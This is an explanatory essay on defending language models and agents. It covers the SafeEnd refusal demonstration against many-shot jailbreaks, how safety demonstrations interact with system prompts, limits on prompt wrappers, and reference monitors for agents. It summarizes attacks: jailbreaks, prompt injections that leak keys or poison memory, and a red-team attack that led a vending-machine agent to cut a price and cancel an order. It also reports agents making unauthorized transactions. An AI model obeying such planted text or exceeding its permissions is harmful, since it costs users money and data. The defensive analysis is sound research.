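An operator who can't retrain a model can still add trusted text to its context. In the theory of poisoning, a few verified items can identify the right answer among several candidates. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to many-shot jailbreaks.

They first examined how the attacker's examples affect the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful question and recorded each model's state at the last token. They plotted these states on two axes that captured most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. After one demonstration, the states lay among those of harmful prompts, which the models refuse. After 16, they formed a separate group on the harmless side.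 The states for 2, 4 and 8 lay in order between the two.

Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as temporary fine-tuning on the attacker's examples. Their defense, SafeEnd, is meant to reverse it. After the user's question, the operator's software adds an exchange in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses. The exchange is the same for every model and attack.

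The researchers tested SafeEnd on two sets of harmful requests, using many-shot jailbreaking, an improved version of it, and two attacks that steer a conversation toward harmful content over several turns. SafeEnd cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 2.8% for Llama and from 45.2% to 1.9% for Qwen. Two defenses that fine-tune the model left Llama's average at about 30% or higher. SafeEnd also worked on closed models. It reduced the success rate of one of the conversational attacks against GPT-4o from 100% to 0% on one set of requests.

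The extra exchange did little harm to ordinary use. Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusal rate on one benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The defense added about 0.05 seconds per answer.

Some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. Qwen's undefended rate with 32 harmful demonstrations is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the test of longer contexts, where it reaches 39.5% only at 256. The size of Qwen's improvement at 32 demonstrations is therefore uncertain, though the rates with SafeEnd are low in both tests.

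### Does temporary fine-tuning explain the result?

The argument for SafeEnd starts from the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, in which reading a context has the same effect as a small change to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues then write the state after N harmful demonstrations as the state after one training step on them. If the step is small, the change in the state Z for a question x is approximately

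ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ,

where η is the step size and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on demonstration i. This is a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to η. It is least reliable for large changes, and a shift that turns a refusal into compliance may not be small.

A more basic gap is that the derivation assumes, without proving, that reading the demonstrations acts like a training step on them. Dherin and colleagues' theorem does not justify this assumption, because it holds for any text, even in an untrained network.

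The formula doesn't predict the observed drift either. It divides by N, so if every demonstration has the same gradient, 16 of them move the state as far as one. For the drift to grow with more demonstrations, the step size would have to grow with N. It is unclear whether a model adds or averages the effects of demonstrations, which also leaves it unclear whether the number of poisoned demonstrations matters or their fraction of the total.

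SafeEnd's success is also hard to explain, because one safety demonstration has to offset many harmful ones. If every demonstration pushed the model's state equally hard, one safety demonstration against 32 harmful ones would still leave a net harmful push of 31 units. Chen and colleagues propose that the safety demonstration pushes harder. Safety training teaches a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests with much the same refusal, so they argue that one refusal produces a large, concentrated gradient, while harmful examples produce weak, scattered ones. Their experiments measure attack success, not the sizes of these gradients. With SafeEnd, attack success stayed below about 4% in all four models tested as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256, even though enough harmful examples should eventually outweigh any push of fixed size. The combined push from the harmful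 examples may level off, or the defense may work in some other way.

The effect of position suggests another mechanism. On one set of requests, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 63.5% of the time against Llama with no defense.

| Safety demonstration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At the start of the context | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful demonstrations | 42.5% |
| After the question | 4.2% |

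If the effects simply added up, their order would not matter. A rival defense that inserts ten safety examples lowered the rate only to 55.0%, so one well-placed example lowered it far more than ten did. Llama also processes text from left to right, so its internal state at each token depends only on earlier tokens. Text added after the question therefore cannot change the state at the question itself, where the correction happens under this argument. It can only affect later states, including the one where the model begins its reply.

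A simpler explanation is that the model gives extra weight to the last text in its context, as Dai and Patel found with harmful demonstrations. With SafeEnd, that text is a refusal. A control that replaced the refusal with an unrelated exchange would show how much of the effect comes from the refusal and how much from interrupting the attacker's pattern.

These tests cover jailbreaks, and none of the attackers knew about the defense. A planted command, such as one to recommend a shop, would often be harmless if it came from the user, so a demonstration of refusing dangerous requests may not help. The closest equivalent for prompt injection would be a trusted demonstration in which an assistant ignores a command in a document and continues with the user's task.

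### When trusted examples do harm

Adding good examples can make a model more or less safe, depending on the system prompt. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined safety demonstrations with two kinds of system prompt: those that give the model an identity, such as a safe AI assistant, and those that give it a task, such as producing safe responses. Across six types of jailbreak, demonstrations improved the safety rate with identity prompts by 2.0% on average and 4.5% at most. With task prompts, they lowered it by 6.6% on average and 21.2% at most.

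Wang and colleagues explain the improvement in Bayesian terms: the demonstrations are further evidence that the model is playing a safe assistant. They attribute the harm to attention. Attention weights sum to one, so if every token gets equal attention, an instruction of L₀ tokens followed by L_F tokens of demonstrations gets a share of

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F).

Adding 450 tokens of examples to a 50-token instruction would reduce the instruction's share of the prompt to a tenth. An identity prompt would be diluted just as much, so dilution alone can't explain why the two kinds of prompt respond in opposite ways. The identity prompt may remain effective because the demonstrations repeat its message. An operator who adds trusted examples should test them with the system prompt they will accompany.

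### What rewriting the prompt cannot do

SafeEnd is a wrapper, a procedure that changes a prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that no wrapper can at once be continuous (similar prompts lead to similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe.

Let f(x) be a score for how unsafe the model's response to prompt x is, and call a prompt safe if f(x) is below a threshold t. The theorem assumes that f is also continuous, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't fall into separate pieces. To see why the theorem holds in a simple case, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and t = 0.5. The wrapper leaves safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave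 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold.

If any one assumption is dropped, a wrapper can make every prompt safe. A discontinuous wrapper can do this by replacing every prompt from 0.5 upward with 0. A wrapper can also replace all prompts with the same safe prompt, though this destroys their content. If the only prompts are 0 and 1, the wrapper can change 1 to 0 without passing through anything in between.

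Real text is discrete, since no prompt lies halfway between two words. Bhatt and colleagues respond by showing that one can always extend scores measured on a finite set of prompts to a continuous function, to which the theorem then applies. But that doesn't require a real wrapper to be continuous. They also prove that, on a finite set, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone and makes every output safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, because a filter that replaces an attack with a harmless prompt is supposed to discard the attack.

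The main theorem also guarantees only that some prompt will end up exactly at the threshold, and that prompt may be harmless if the operator sets a cautious threshold. A stronger result shows that clearly unsafe prompts remain, but only where the score rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it. In tests on 82 groups of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the theorem predicted that three groups would remain unsafe with a smooth wrapper, and all three did. Wrappers that could jump did better, with the number of unsafe groups falling from 55 to none as the researchers let these wrappers move prompts further.

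SafeEnd adds text to every prompt, so it changes safe prompts too. A variant of the theorem covers wrappers that keep the scores of safe prompts roughly the same, and would apply to SafeEnd if SafeEnd were continuous in the required sense. Neither version covers adversarial training, changes to the model's architecture, or software that rejects a prompt or blocks an action.

### Limiting what an agent can do

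Blocking an action requires no theory of how a model learns. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that might be malicious. Software outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every action against a policy before it takes place. The agent gets only the permissions its task requires, and the system controls where sensitive information can go.

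Suppose the museum assistant can search the web, read the visitor's email and buy tickets. The operator's software could record when untrusted text enters the context and, from then on, block purchases and messages to new addresses unless the visitor approves them. The reseller's page might still cause the model to attempt a purchase, but the software would block it. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of planted pages, how persuasive they are, k, ε, the position of the text or whether the model adds evidence or averages it.

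A written policy in the context doesn't give this guarantee. OpenAI gives its agents instructions that say when to ask for the user's approval, and tested their effect in realistic workplace tasks that were deliberately ambiguous. The instructions reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The model has to read and apply the policy, and may misjudge it like anything else in the context, whereas a monitor outside the model applies its rules regardless of what the model concludes.

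Such limits protect only against what their rules cover. In one case that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes, the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common network-testing command, so a planted instruction could use that command to leak secret keys. In another, text from a web page got into ChatGPT's long-term memory and caused the app to send later conversations to an attacker. A rule against saving third-party text as the user's own preferences would have blocked that attack.

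GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine in OpenAI's office shows how specific the rules may need to be. The attack got the AI agent running the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed, and to cancel another customer's order. Whatever the agent had read, a minimum price based on each item's cost would have prevented that price cut, and letting only the buyer cancel an order would have prevented the cancellation.

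Writing rules in advance is harder for an assistant that takes on any task its user describes. The right permissions depend on a request in ordinary language and can change as the work proceeds. If a user asks the assistant to find and buy the cheapest ticket, the purchase depends on untrusted pages, and blocking it would defeat the request. The assistant could ask for approval, but the user may give it without checking. It is also difficult to trace which passage influenced an action, because a model mixes everything in its context. Without that information, software has to treat every action after the model reads untrusted text as possibly tainted, which is safe but restrictive.

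Limits on actions do not prevent wrong answers either. If the assistant accepts the reseller's false ticket price of 30 euros, it can repeat that price to the visitor without using any permission the operator could remove. Protection against false content still depends on how the model weighs its sources, or on software that compares them before the model answers.
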